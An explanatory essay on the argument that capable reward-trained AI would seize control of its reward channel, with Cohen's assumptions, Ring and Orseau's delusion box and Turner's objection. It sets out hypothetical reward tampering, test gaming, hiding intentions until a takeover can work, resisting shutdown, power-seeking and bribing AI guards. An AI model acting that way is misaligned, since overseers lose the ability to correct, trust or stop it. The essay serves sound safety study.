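# The argument that reward-trained AI will seize control of its reward, and the case for AI without goals

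## Reward, agents and predictors

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers have used it to build programs that beat people at chess and Go, and it is now a standard part of training the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Several researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, think the method has a flaw that will become serious only in very capable systems, which may pursue the score itself by taking control of whatever produces it. Bengio proposes making the most capable systems predictors, which estimate what is true and have no goals. Both the concern and the proposal rely on some basic machine learning and on a few terms that people in the field use loosely.

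### What reinforcement learning maximises

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* traces the underlying problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients to cure as many as possible. Choosing a treatment is an action and a cure is a reward. The doctor does not know at the start how the action affects the reward, and has to find out while treating patients.

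In the modern version, a system observes the state of its environment at each time step and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward, which is a number. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy world in which a character on a grid can push rocks and diamonds. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks in it. The training procedure searches for a policy that collects more total reward, and should find one that fetches diamonds, even though nobody programs the character to do so.

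"In total" needs a definition, because rewards arrive at different times. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the usual target as the expected sum of discounted future rewards. For a policy π it is

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. E is the average over everything left to chance. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, it counts for about 90%, and a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37%. A reward of 1 at every step forever would total 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. So γ largely determines the horizon, meaning how far ahead reward still matters to the choice of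 action. Everitt and colleagues instead leave out the discount and set the horizon by stopping the sum after a fixed number of steps.

### How developers train language models

A language model's training begins without any reward. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The chipmaker NVIDIA, in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), reports using 20 trillion tokens. Developers then usually fine-tune the network on examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. For Nemotron, other language models wrote many of those examples.

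Reinforcement learning comes after that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides it into two main forms by where the reward comes from. In the older form, it comes from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then trains to get a high score from the reward model. In the newer form, a program checks the result, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. The guide calls the newer form the dominant one for building reasoning models and agents.

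The Chinese company DeepSeek used both, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes them in detail. For mathematics, the reward was 1 if the model's final answer matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Trained with simple rules like this and no learned reward model, an early version improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. For helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. A language model, queried four times per pair, chose the better answer, so the preferences reflected human judgment only indirectly. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that large-scale training tends to exploit their mistakes. For general tasks, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

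How a reward changes the network is fairly simple in outline. For each question DeepSeek's procedure sampled 16 answers and scored them all. It then gave each answer an "advantage", which measures how far that answer's reward r lies above or below the group's average:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Two further terms in the formula limit how far the policy can move in one update and penalise drift from a reference copy.

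This procedure has no discount factor. Each answer receives one score, at the end, so the sum of rewards has a single term. Nothing that happens after the task ends counts toward the score, though the task itself can be long. NVIDIA, for example, let its model take up to 200 turns on a programming problem before scoring the result.

### The path of one reward

In a programming problem of that sort, the model receives a software project with a known bug. It issues commands, reads files and produces a patch, a set of edits meant to fix the bug. A separate program, the verifier, runs tests that the model has not seen and outputs a reward of 1 or 0, which the computer stores in memory. The training program reads the reward and compares it with the scores of other attempts at the same problem to calculate the advantages. It then overwrites the network's weights, so the next attempt comes from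 a slightly different network.

When people do the scoring, the path is longer and runs through a screen, a rater's eyes and judgement, a mouse click, a stored rating and often a reward model trained on such ratings. The reward channel is the whole physical process, including the people, that determines, records and delivers the reward. Bengio and colleagues point out that the computer holding the reward is part of the world in which a general-purpose agent acts, whereas textbook theory places the channel outside the environment, where no action can affect it.

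A system could get a high reward without doing the intended task at several points along the path.

| Point on the path | In the bug-fixing task | Unintended route to a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| The work | The patch | Specification gaming: a patch that passes the tests and leaves the bug in place |
| The input to the reward function | What the tests read, or what a rater sees | Input tampering: feeding the tests false data, or hiding a failure from the rater |
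| The reward function | The test program, or the reward model and the ratings that train it | Reward-function tampering: rewriting the tests so that everything passes |
| The record | The stored 1 or 0 | Overwriting the number, which Everitt and colleagues also count as reward-function tampering |

NVIDIA took precautions against one kind of specification gaming. The project files came with their later history, which included the real fix, so a model could have looked it up and copied it. The engineers deleted that history and blocked the commands that might have fetched it again over the network. A copied patch would have passed the tests without any tampering, and the stored 1 would have accurately recorded the result. The reward channel would have worked as built, but the reward would not have measured the skill NVIDIA was trying to train.

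For tampering, Everitt and colleagues go back to their rocks and diamonds. In one variant the character can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds in view, so it pays out for the pictures. That is input tampering. In another variant the grid itself contains the settings of the reward function:

reward = D × (diamonds in goal area) + K × (rocks in goal area)

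The designers intend D to be +1 and K to be −1, but the character can switch either value between −1 and +1 by stepping on certain tiles. The highest-scoring policy sets both to +1 and then pushes everything, including rocks, into the goal area. A user in the grid resets D and K to their intended values whenever the character walks past. Everitt and colleagues also count steering around the user as tampering, because it keeps a wrong reward function in place.

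The boundaries are less firm than they appear in the table. Whether an act is tampering depends on what the designers regarded as part of the reward function and what they assumed would stay untouched. Without those assumptions, nothing sets the special tiles apart from the others. Everitt and colleagues themselves describe input tampering as one variety of gaming. Older writing calls all of these "reward hacking". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used that term for a cleaning robot that disables its own vision because it earns reward when it sees no mess. Under the division above, that is input tampering. Bengio and colleagues keep "reward hacking" for specification gaming and treat reward tampering as something further. Their argument depends most on whether the channel is still intact.

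Unlike the earlier terms, reward-seeking concerns the reason for a behaviour rather than its place on the path. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, meaning whatever scores or monitors it, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper gives a hand-picked example from a version of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. A user asked for an odd number, but a block of data attached to the request showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request and gave an even number, without interfering with anything.

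As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model's behaviour looks the same as that of a model that simply does the task. A model can also game its specification without seeking reward, by picking up a trick that scores well without having any notion of a grader. Højmark and colleagues add that a model might seek reward for its own sake or instrumentally, because it helps with another goal such as avoiding modification, and their definition covers both.

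### Agents and predictors

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and break it into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system; a person with locked-in syndrome, conscious but unable to move, has none, however intelligent they are. Intelligence is knowledge and the ability to reason from it. A system is goal-directed, on their account, if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal, so that the preference is arbitrary and could have been the reverse. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would eliminate most of the risk of losing control.

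Their case of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, shows how fine the line around goal-directedness is. Take one that forecasts rain. The true probability is p, the program states a probability q, and training scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happened. Its expected score is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and this is highest when q = p. Training pulls the forecast towards the truth and in no other direction, so Bengio and colleagues do not call the program goal-directed. Now suppose the developer counts rainy days double. The best forecast becomes q = 2p/(1 + p), and on a day with an even chance of rain the program states 67%. That, for them, is already a preference. It is a very thin one, and a program with no means of acting on the weather is still a long way from being an agent.

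By the same reasoning, a language model fresh from pretraining has no goals, since it only models the distribution of human text. Bengio and colleagues think that reinforcement learning from human feedback typically gives it some. Even without that training, a developer can use the model to pursue a goal by writing a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that calls the model repeatedly and decides what to do with its answers. The code describes a person with some aim, has the model continue the text, and treats the continuation as the next action.

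An agent is a system that pursues a goal by selecting its outputs for their effects on the world. A predictor outputs probabilities for statements without selecting them for their effects. Its forecasts may still have effects, as when a published election forecast changes how people vote, but those effects play no part in determining the probabilities it outputs.

A chess engine falls between an agent and a predictor. It ranks winning above losing and chooses moves for their effect on the game, so Bengio and colleagues count it as goal-directed. But it can only make chess moves and its knowledge covers only chess, so it is an agent only within a very small world. Many engines also contain a predictor, a network that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The network would make the same estimates on its own, but a little ordinary code has to compare them for the available moves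 and play the best one.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from reward may conclude that the reward itself is the goal, since no observation could refute this. In their view, the agent would then have an incentive to take control of the reward channel. Bengio and colleagues add that the agent must stay switched on to keep this control, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown and to gain power over anyone who might try to switch it off. They conclude that the most capable AI systems should be predictors with no goals of their own, a design they call Scientist AI.

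## The argument and its premises

Bengio and colleagues introduce the argument with an analogy about training a bear. A trainer gives a cub a fish whenever it does a trick, and this works because the cub has no other way to get the fish. The cub grows into a grizzly that understands its own strength. It can now take the fish from the trainer's hands, so it has no more reason to do tricks. The trainer handed out the fish correctly, but the cub learned how to get fish, and doing tricks was the best way only while it was weak.

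In the AI version, a location in a computer's memory takes the place of the fish. Whatever the task was, and whether a person or a program scored it, each success in training ended with the computer storing a high number there. A simple system may learn only which behaviour goes with high scores. A system that understands reinforcement learning and how its own computer implements it could notice that every success ended with a high stored number. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system, if it acts for the sake of reward, would be justified in concluding that it only needs to change that number to perform perfectly from then on. Changing the number would also earn more reward than doing tasks, because a system that does its tasks earns the maximum only when it receives a request and satisfies it, while one that controls the memory location can have the maximum at every time step.

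Developers watch a system closely during training, so it would probably never get the chance to tamper with its reward then. Bengio and colleagues still see a risk, because the system could work out later what its past rewards had consisted of. They class the result as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one elsewhere. In an experiment with a video game, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that usually lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

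The coin agent had plainly learned the wrong thing, yet Bengio and colleagues call tampering the "uniquely correct" way for an AI to generalise. The two descriptions are compatible because tampering can be correct by the standard of long-run reward even though it isn't what the developers wanted. But long-run reward is the training formula's standard, and a network that has seen only cases where doing the task also raises the reward may have learned to aim for either one.

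Changing the number would not be enough, because operators who noticed would change it back or switch the system off. Bengio and colleagues derive the remaining steps from the agent's goal of maximising the sum of its reward over the whole future. Such an agent does best if nobody ever ends the tampering, so its best plan includes preventing shutdown. It also needs electricity and spare parts for as long as reward counts, which could give it a reason to control much of the economy. Because the agent would lose all later reward if a takeover attempt failed, it would wait until it had a workable plan, and would hide its intentions and acquire power in the meantime. The reward available after a takeover might be so much larger than ordinary reward that the agent would earn ordinary reward beforehand only to avoid suspicion.

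If that is right, good behaviour is weak evidence that a very capable system is safe, because a dangerous one would behave well too. Less capable systems would probably misjudge their chances and give themselves away, so experiments on them can still be informative.

### Optimal behaviour and trained behaviour

This account conflates a claim about the policy that would score highest on a given objective with a claim about the policy that a training run actually produces. The argument has five premises when these claims are kept separate.

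1. The reward channel of a general-purpose agent is part of the world in which the agent acts.
2. Some course of action open to the agent would give it control of the channel, and with it more reward than doing its tasks as intended.
3. Reward counts over a long horizon, and people would end the tampering if they could. The agent therefore gets the most reward by also making sure that they cannot.

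These premises imply that the policy with the highest expected long-run reward takes control of the reward channel and stops people from interfering.

4. Training a sufficiently capable system on reward produces a policy that chooses actions for the reward it expects from them, where "reward" means whatever the channel delivers.
5. Such a system will at some point be able to find the best course of action and carry it out against human opposition.

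With these premises added, the conclusion is that a real system trained on reward will, if it is capable enough, try to take control of its reward channel and resist shutdown.

The conclusion about optimal behaviour follows from premises 1 to 3 and the formula for total reward. It doesn't depend on the agent being a neural network, and it assumes almost nothing about the agent's psychology. It holds even in the grid world of rocks and diamonds, where the highest-scoring policy steps on the tiles that alter the reward function.

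In that grid, however, an agent can wander onto the tiles during training and get reward for it. The systems that worry Bengio and colleagues don't get reward this way during training. DeepSeek's procedure, for example, makes high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose one policy aims to solve the problem and another aims to get a 1 stored in memory, and suppose that solving the problem is the only available way to get the 1. The two policies produce the same answers and receive the same rewards, so the scores don't favour either one. Premise 4 therefore needs other support.

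Bengio and colleagues argue that a system with a good model of the world can reason about consequences it has never met, so it could tamper with its reward without having practised. They also say that a trained agent keeps acting to maximise the reward its training led it to anticipate, even if no reward ever arrives after deployment. The first point is plausible for very capable systems, but it concerns only the ability to tamper. The second comes close to asserting premise 4 outright, and many critics reject it because they think reward shapes a system without becoming its goal.

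Premise 3 also depends on how developers set up training. DeepSeek's procedure, for example, gives no weight to anything that happens after a task ends, so a policy that was optimal for that objective alone would gain nothing by continuing to run afterwards. The conclusion about shutdown therefore holds only if developers train on longer horizons or the network generalises to them.

Part of the conclusion could hold even if premise 4 is false. Bengio and colleagues also argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gain power, because both help it reach the goal. Developers might add a safety goal to restrain the agent, and Bengio and colleagues expect that a perfectly specified one would remove most of the danger. But they think it far more likely that the safety goal would be imperfect and conflict with the main goal, and that the agent would look for loopholes.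 So a system that did not care about its reward might still resist shutdown in order to achieve some other goal. It would have no particular reason to take control of the reward channel, except perhaps to stop further training from changing its goals.

### Two hypotheses about the source of reward

Cohen and colleagues give a more formal version. Their agent learns a model of how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and takes the actions that the model predicts will bring the most reward. Cohen and Hutter explain the central example in The Conversation. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The example assumes that this number is correct, which sets aside the usual difficulty of defining a reward that captures what people want. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

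As the agent learns, it should come up with at least two hypotheses about what determines the reward. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. "Distal" means far from the agent's own computation, and "proximal" means close to it. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen mentions others, such as that reward equals the number that travels down the wire once the program has read the image, but two are enough to show the problem.

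As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been equal. Both hypotheses therefore give the past rewards the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged:

P(proximal | data) / P(distal | data) = P(proximal) / P(distal)

More observations of the same kind would not change the odds between the proximal and distal hypotheses, however many there were, so the odds depend on how plausible each hypothesis was before any data came in. In Hutter's theory of ideal agents, each extra bit needed to write down a hypothesis halves its initial weight. If the proximal hypothesis takes ten more bits than the distal one, it starts at odds of about 1 to 1,000 and is still worth some attention, but if it takes a hundred more, it is negligible.

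An experiment can distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The reward has to be 1, because the program reads whatever image the camera supplies and the box affects the reward only through the camera. This result refutes the distal hypothesis, and from then on the agent plans to keep a 1 in front of the camera. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a similar example, in which an agent rewarded when its camera detects a smile glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

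Whether the experiment is worth running depends on how many steps remain. For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 0.6 per step from ordinary work, and gives a 1% probability to the proximal hypothesis, under which it could get 1 per step. With T steps left, finding out is worth roughly 0.01 × 0.4 × T, ignoring any reward lost in securing control afterwards. With a million steps left, that is 4,000, far more than the 0.6 the agent would lose by spending one step on the test. With five steps left, it is only 0.02, so the agent would do better to keep working.

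Developers might try to teach the agent that covering the camera does not count by holding up sheets of paper during training and pressing a button that marks the reward as invalid. Cohen says in the interview that this only complicates the proximal hypothesis, which becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". This version still fits all the data. Cohen does not rule out that enough complications of this kind could make the hypothesis so unwieldy that the agent never takes it seriously, and he says he would like people to investigate this.

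Cohen's interviewers also asked why an agent able to do all this would not simply alter its own code, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that it would have to do both, because an agent that only changed the number in its memory would expect the operators to shut it down the next day. It would also have no reason to stop once it was nearly safe. If it could raise its probability of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would do so, because its objective doesn't penalize using energy. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, and would leave none for growing food.

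This last step requires a much stricter maximiser than the earlier steps do. The improvement in Cohen's example is worth less than a millionth of the total reward, and a system that maximised only approximately might well ignore it. But avoiding shutdown could protect nearly all of the reward, so even that system would have reason to do it. One can therefore doubt that the agent would use every joule on Earth and still accept that it would resist being switched off.

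The distal hypothesis could also lead to trouble. Cohen grants that an agent convinced of it might seek power to make sure that the world really did go well. In the magic-box example that would be good behaviour by definition, since the box measures exactly what people care about, but no real reward is guaranteed to do so.

Cohen's agent keeps receiving reward and learning from it while it works, which lets it test its hypotheses. The system in Bengio and colleagues' bear analogy may have finished training and may never receive another reward, so it has to reach the same conclusion just by thinking about how its training worked. A chatbot whose weights stay fixed after release is closer to the second case. For such a system, the sheet-of-paper test shows why the training data are ambiguous, but not how the system would resolve the ambiguity.

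### The six assumptions and Cohen's odds

The argument in the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne depends on six assumptions. Cohen has since estimated the probability that each fails, deliberately choosing figures more hopeful than his real views. The estimates apply to extremely advanced agents whose developers make no special effort to avoid the problem, and they account for how widespread the failure would be. For example, the first entry for assumption 2 gives a 40% chance that it fails for at least 40% of such agents.

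| Assumption | Its work in the argument | Cohen's optimistic odds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does | The agent thinks of the proximal hypothesis, because people can | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. An advanced agent is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning and to act rationally on them | The agent runs a test that is worth its cost | 40% for at least 40% of agents; 10% for at least 80%; 5% for at least 90% |
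| 3. An advanced agent is not likely to have a large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis | The hypothesis stays plausible enough to test | 25% for at least 35% of agents; 10% for at least 75%; 3% for at least 90% |
| 4. Testing costs little, whichever hypothesis is true | The test is worth running | 30% for at least 30% of agents; 10% for at least 70%; 3% for at least 90% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument could rule an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Some way of controlling the reward channel exists | 15% for at least 10% of agents |
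| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible | People cannot stop the agent | 5% for at least 1% of agents |

Assumption 1 includes premise 4, though its wording does not make this clear, which Cohen has said he regrets. He defends the assumption with an agent that faces one new video game after another and plays each of them 50 times. To do well, the agent has to find out quickly what earns points in each game, test its guesses and then exploit what it has learned. Cohen infers that an agent that is good at getting reward in many different settings must be trying to get reward, which is premise 4. This is the most disputed part of the argument, but one of the parts Cohen doubts least. Even on his hopeful figures, he gives only a 10% chance that the assumption fails for at least one agent in twenty.

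The video games show that a capable agent must be able to treat a score as its goal when a task calls for it, but Cohen's argument also requires the agent to do the same in all its other work. He reasons that an agent that had found the strategy useful in one setting would at least consider it elsewhere, and would discover that it worked there too. That seems a reasonable guess about an agent that keeps learning from reward, but it is less clear for one that has stopped learning.

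Cohen does not expect assumption 3 to hold everywhere. A program that has only ever played chess would never consider the proximal hypothesis, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis involving a planet, a computer that simulates chess games and a memory cell that records the results. An agent that does useful work in the real world already has to model computers, cameras and people, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. Cohen expected developers to build many advanced agents on top of pretrained models of the world, as they do with language-model agents. Pretraining also makes the developers' intended goal easy to represent, which may affect what a network ends up pursuing. But this does not undermine assumption 3, which requires only that the proximal hypothesis remain plausible.

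Assumption 4 fails if the agent has a short horizon, because even a brief test then takes up much of that horizon. It also fails if the agent has stopped learning, since the result of a test could not change its behaviour. If operators would switch the agent off on finding a sheet of paper over the camera, the agent could lose all its future reward by running that test, so it needs a test that people either do not notice or do not mind. Cohen thinks operators are unlikely to be able to prevent every test that would sacrifice little reward.

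Assumption 2 is the most likely to fail widely. Cohen has designed an agent that violates it, and he thinks other developers might violate it by accident when they keep a system's behaviour close to that of the people it imitates.

Assumptions 5 and 6 concern capability. Cohen does not claim that an AI with only human-level ability would be dangerous in this way. He expects an agent that could not defeat its operators to behave, because it would lose reward by trying. He also doubts that using other AI systems as guards would help much. If developers had trained the guards on reward, a more capable agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and he thinks they would have no reason to refuse. The offer works only if the guards want reward in the same sense as the stronger agent and expect that agent to keep its promise.

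Cohen then gives an optimistic estimate of 10% for the chance that every such agent breaks at least one of the six assumptions. He adds the other ways humanity might survive, mostly by governments or other groups preventing anyone from deploying such agents, and arrives at no more than a 61% chance of survival. That leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe if someone develops human-level AI by 2070.

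These are one researcher's judgements, and the 10% is for a very demanding condition, which fails if there is a single exception anywhere in the world. Little can be inferred from it about how a typical agent would behave. A reader could think that most advanced agents would violate at least one of the assumptions and still agree with Cohen that some careless developer would eventually build one that satisfied them all.

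### Where the argument comes from

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives an early formal version of the argument. It studies agents modelled on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, which no real computer could run. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", a device that can alter observations before they reach the agent. The agent chooses the program that the box runs. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but a reward-maximising agent can set it to report a reward of 1 for ever.

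Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the existence of such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Ring and Orseau calculate that the agent will use the box, at the latest, once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work switches by the time it is 67% sure of the box. An agent that expects 0.9 has less to gain from switching, so it may wait until it is 91% sure.

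Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always sets its own reward to 0. The original agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its code survives, so it only has to plan for survival. They conclude that the best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its code. Bengio and colleagues made the same step from tampering to self-preservation in 2025.

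*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves present most of them as "statements" and "arguments". A larger gap is that Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to believe in the box. The two hypotheses and the easy test in the 2022 paper help to fill that gap, because they give the agent a reason to explore.

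Like a reward-maximiser, an agent that aims to predict its observations correctly would use the box, by feeding itself a sequence that is easy to predict. Of the four learning agents that Ring and Orseau examined, only the one that seeks surprising information would avoid relying on the box. Their result shows that aiming for accuracy does not stop an agent from manipulating its observations when it can. It does not cover a system that makes predictions without choosing them for their effects, which is the kind Bengio wants to build.

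*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the subject to working machine-learning researchers by including reward hacking among its five practical problems. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues took it into policy with *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. Their co-authors included the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Bengio. They argue that an advanced system has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if developers give it the objective of maximising its reward and at some point withhold that reward. They extend the concern to any agent that plans over a long period, whether or not it was trained on reward. Since testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent, they propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the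 resources needed to do so.

Other arguments reach a similar conclusion from the idea of rationality. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps it has what it started with and is three pennies poorer. On this view, an agent that avoids all such losses must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some consistent measure, called a utility function. With almost any utility function, staying in operation and acquiring resources would be useful. Critics reply that having to maximise some utility function places almost no limit on behaviour, because even a system that does nothing maximises a utility function that gives the highest value to doing nothing.

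The argument from reward avoids that reply because it starts with a real training method, in which developers define a number and adjust a network to increase it. Proponents can therefore specify what the system would seek and where it would find it. This specificity also makes the argument easier to refute. It does not apply to systems trained in other ways, and its prediction about the reward channel fails if networks do not take the number as their goal.

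In November 2026, Paul Christiano brought a related worry, that AI could take over, to a wide audience when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano called the chance of an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could no longer stop them.

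Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes the reasoning behind the lectures, which is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Like Bengio and Cohen's argument, this reasoning includes the idea that a system can come to aim at its score. However, it does not require the system to discover a memory location or test hypotheses about a camera, and gaming a grader leaves the reward channel intact. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. For superintelligence, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping people in control.

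## Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

Premise 4 is that a capable system trained on reward will choose its actions for the reward it expects from them. The best-known objection comes from Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, who argued in 2022 that people who accept the premise confuse what a training procedure does with the trained system's goal. He proposed a behavioural test: a system is a "reward optimiser" if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward, even if it contains no explicit representation of reward. Turner expected that training would not normally produce such systems.

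### What a reward strengthens

Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. Before the first bite, the person thinks that the evening will be fun, that the shop is close and that it is time to take out a wallet. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Since none of those thoughts was about reward, the person gets better at getting pizza without caring more about reward.

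Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations the robot's network had just used to recognise rubbish and steer its arm. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but Turner questions whether it would. Its decisions so far have favoured getting rubbish into bins, and an update that reinforced button-pressing would make it worse at that. A robot that could foresee this would have a reason to leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the argument, added that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone else from changing its goals.

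Turner argues that training need not favour systems that want a high score, even though it keeps whatever scores well, because selecting for reward selects just as much for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system gets reward only on reaching a certain place, and that place has the only red object in sight, training selects equally for reaching the place and for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but the people it produced mostly want other things. This argument refutes the general rule that selecting for X yields a system that wants X, but it doesn't show how often selection does produce such a system.

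Turner also described how a reward optimiser could arise. If the diner thinks "this pizza is going to be rewarding" and then eats it, the reward strengthens that thought too, and enough repetitions could produce someone who acts for the sake of reward. The objection therefore depends on which thoughts are present when the reward comes. In 2022 Turner saw no more reason for an agent early in training to think about reward than about the colour of the walls.

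### One reward history, several goals

The coin-collecting agent shows that a history of rewards can reveal little about what an agent is aiming for. As long as the coin was at the end of the level, several different aims would have led to the same moves and rewards.

| Possible aim | Coin at the end of the level | Coin moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | Runs to the end and is paid | Goes to the coin and is paid |
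| Reach the end of the level | Runs to the end and is paid | Runs to the end for nothing |
| Get reward, knowing that the coin pays | Runs to the end and is paid | Goes to the coin and is paid |
| Get reward, believing that the end of the level pays | Runs to the end and is paid | Runs to the end for nothing |

The real agent ran to the end. That rules out the first and third aims, and shows that a correctly specified reward need not give a system the goal its designers intended. It does not strictly rule out the fourth, although for such a simple program, saying that it believes the end brings reward adds nothing to saying that it heads for the end. In a system that can reason about its own training, the second and fourth aims could lead to different behavior, because a system with the fourth aim would change course if it learned the truth about the coin.

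Tampering raises a further difficulty, because the reward history doesn't contain any. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives the objective for a basic training method called REINFORCE, applied to language models:

θ* = argmax E[ R(x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a question from the training set, y for an answer that the model itself samples, and R for the reward. The best possible weights under this formula may well be ones that tamper. But no computer can average over every possible answer, so the training program samples some answers and pushes the weights in the direction

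R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

which is the direction that makes the sampled answer y more probable, scaled by its reward. An answer that the model never samples adds nothing to the update. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of tampering on any attempt, and training consists of ten million attempts. The chance that tampering occurs even once is about 1%. In the other 99% of training runs, no update ever rewards it.

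Theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms reach the optimal policy, but they typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that the theorems do not apply to a real robot, because it would soon destroy itself if it tried everything.

This protection would fail if the model happened to tamper successfully during training. Under DeepSeek's formula, if one answer in a group of 16 earns a 1 by tampering and the other 15 earn 0, the tampering answer gets an advantage of about +3.87, more than double the +1.73 that each correct answer gets when four of the 16 succeed. Behaviour that was never sampled can also become more probable, because every update changes weights that the network also uses for other answers. Bengio and colleagues rely on this kind of generalisation, which the formula neither predicts nor rules out, when they suggest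 that a system could tamper without having practised.

### Cohen's reply

Cohen accepts that in some settings an agent can collect a great deal of reward without aiming for it. For example, an agent that only ever plays chess can just try to win. It would differ from a reward-seeking agent only in that it never considers whether anything besides winning might lead to reward.

Cohen tries to rule out this possibility with the example of an agent that keeps meeting unfamiliar video games. Suppose that touching blue squares earns points in one game and loses them in the next. An agent that has only learned to seek blue squares will do well at the first game and badly at the second. To do well at both, it has to use the reward to work out what earns points in each game. When Cohen put this case to his critics on Twitter, they replied that the agent could, as people do, start with some expectation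 of what counts as success in a game and adjust it while playing. Cohen answered that when reward is the measure of success, learning what causes success and then doing it is the same as learning what causes reward and then doing it. He received no further answer, and he urges readers to regard the point as settled.

He agrees with the critics that an agent may well consider the distal hypothesis, which is that reward comes from the state of the world the designers care about. But he thinks they wrongly assume that it would consider no other hypothesis.

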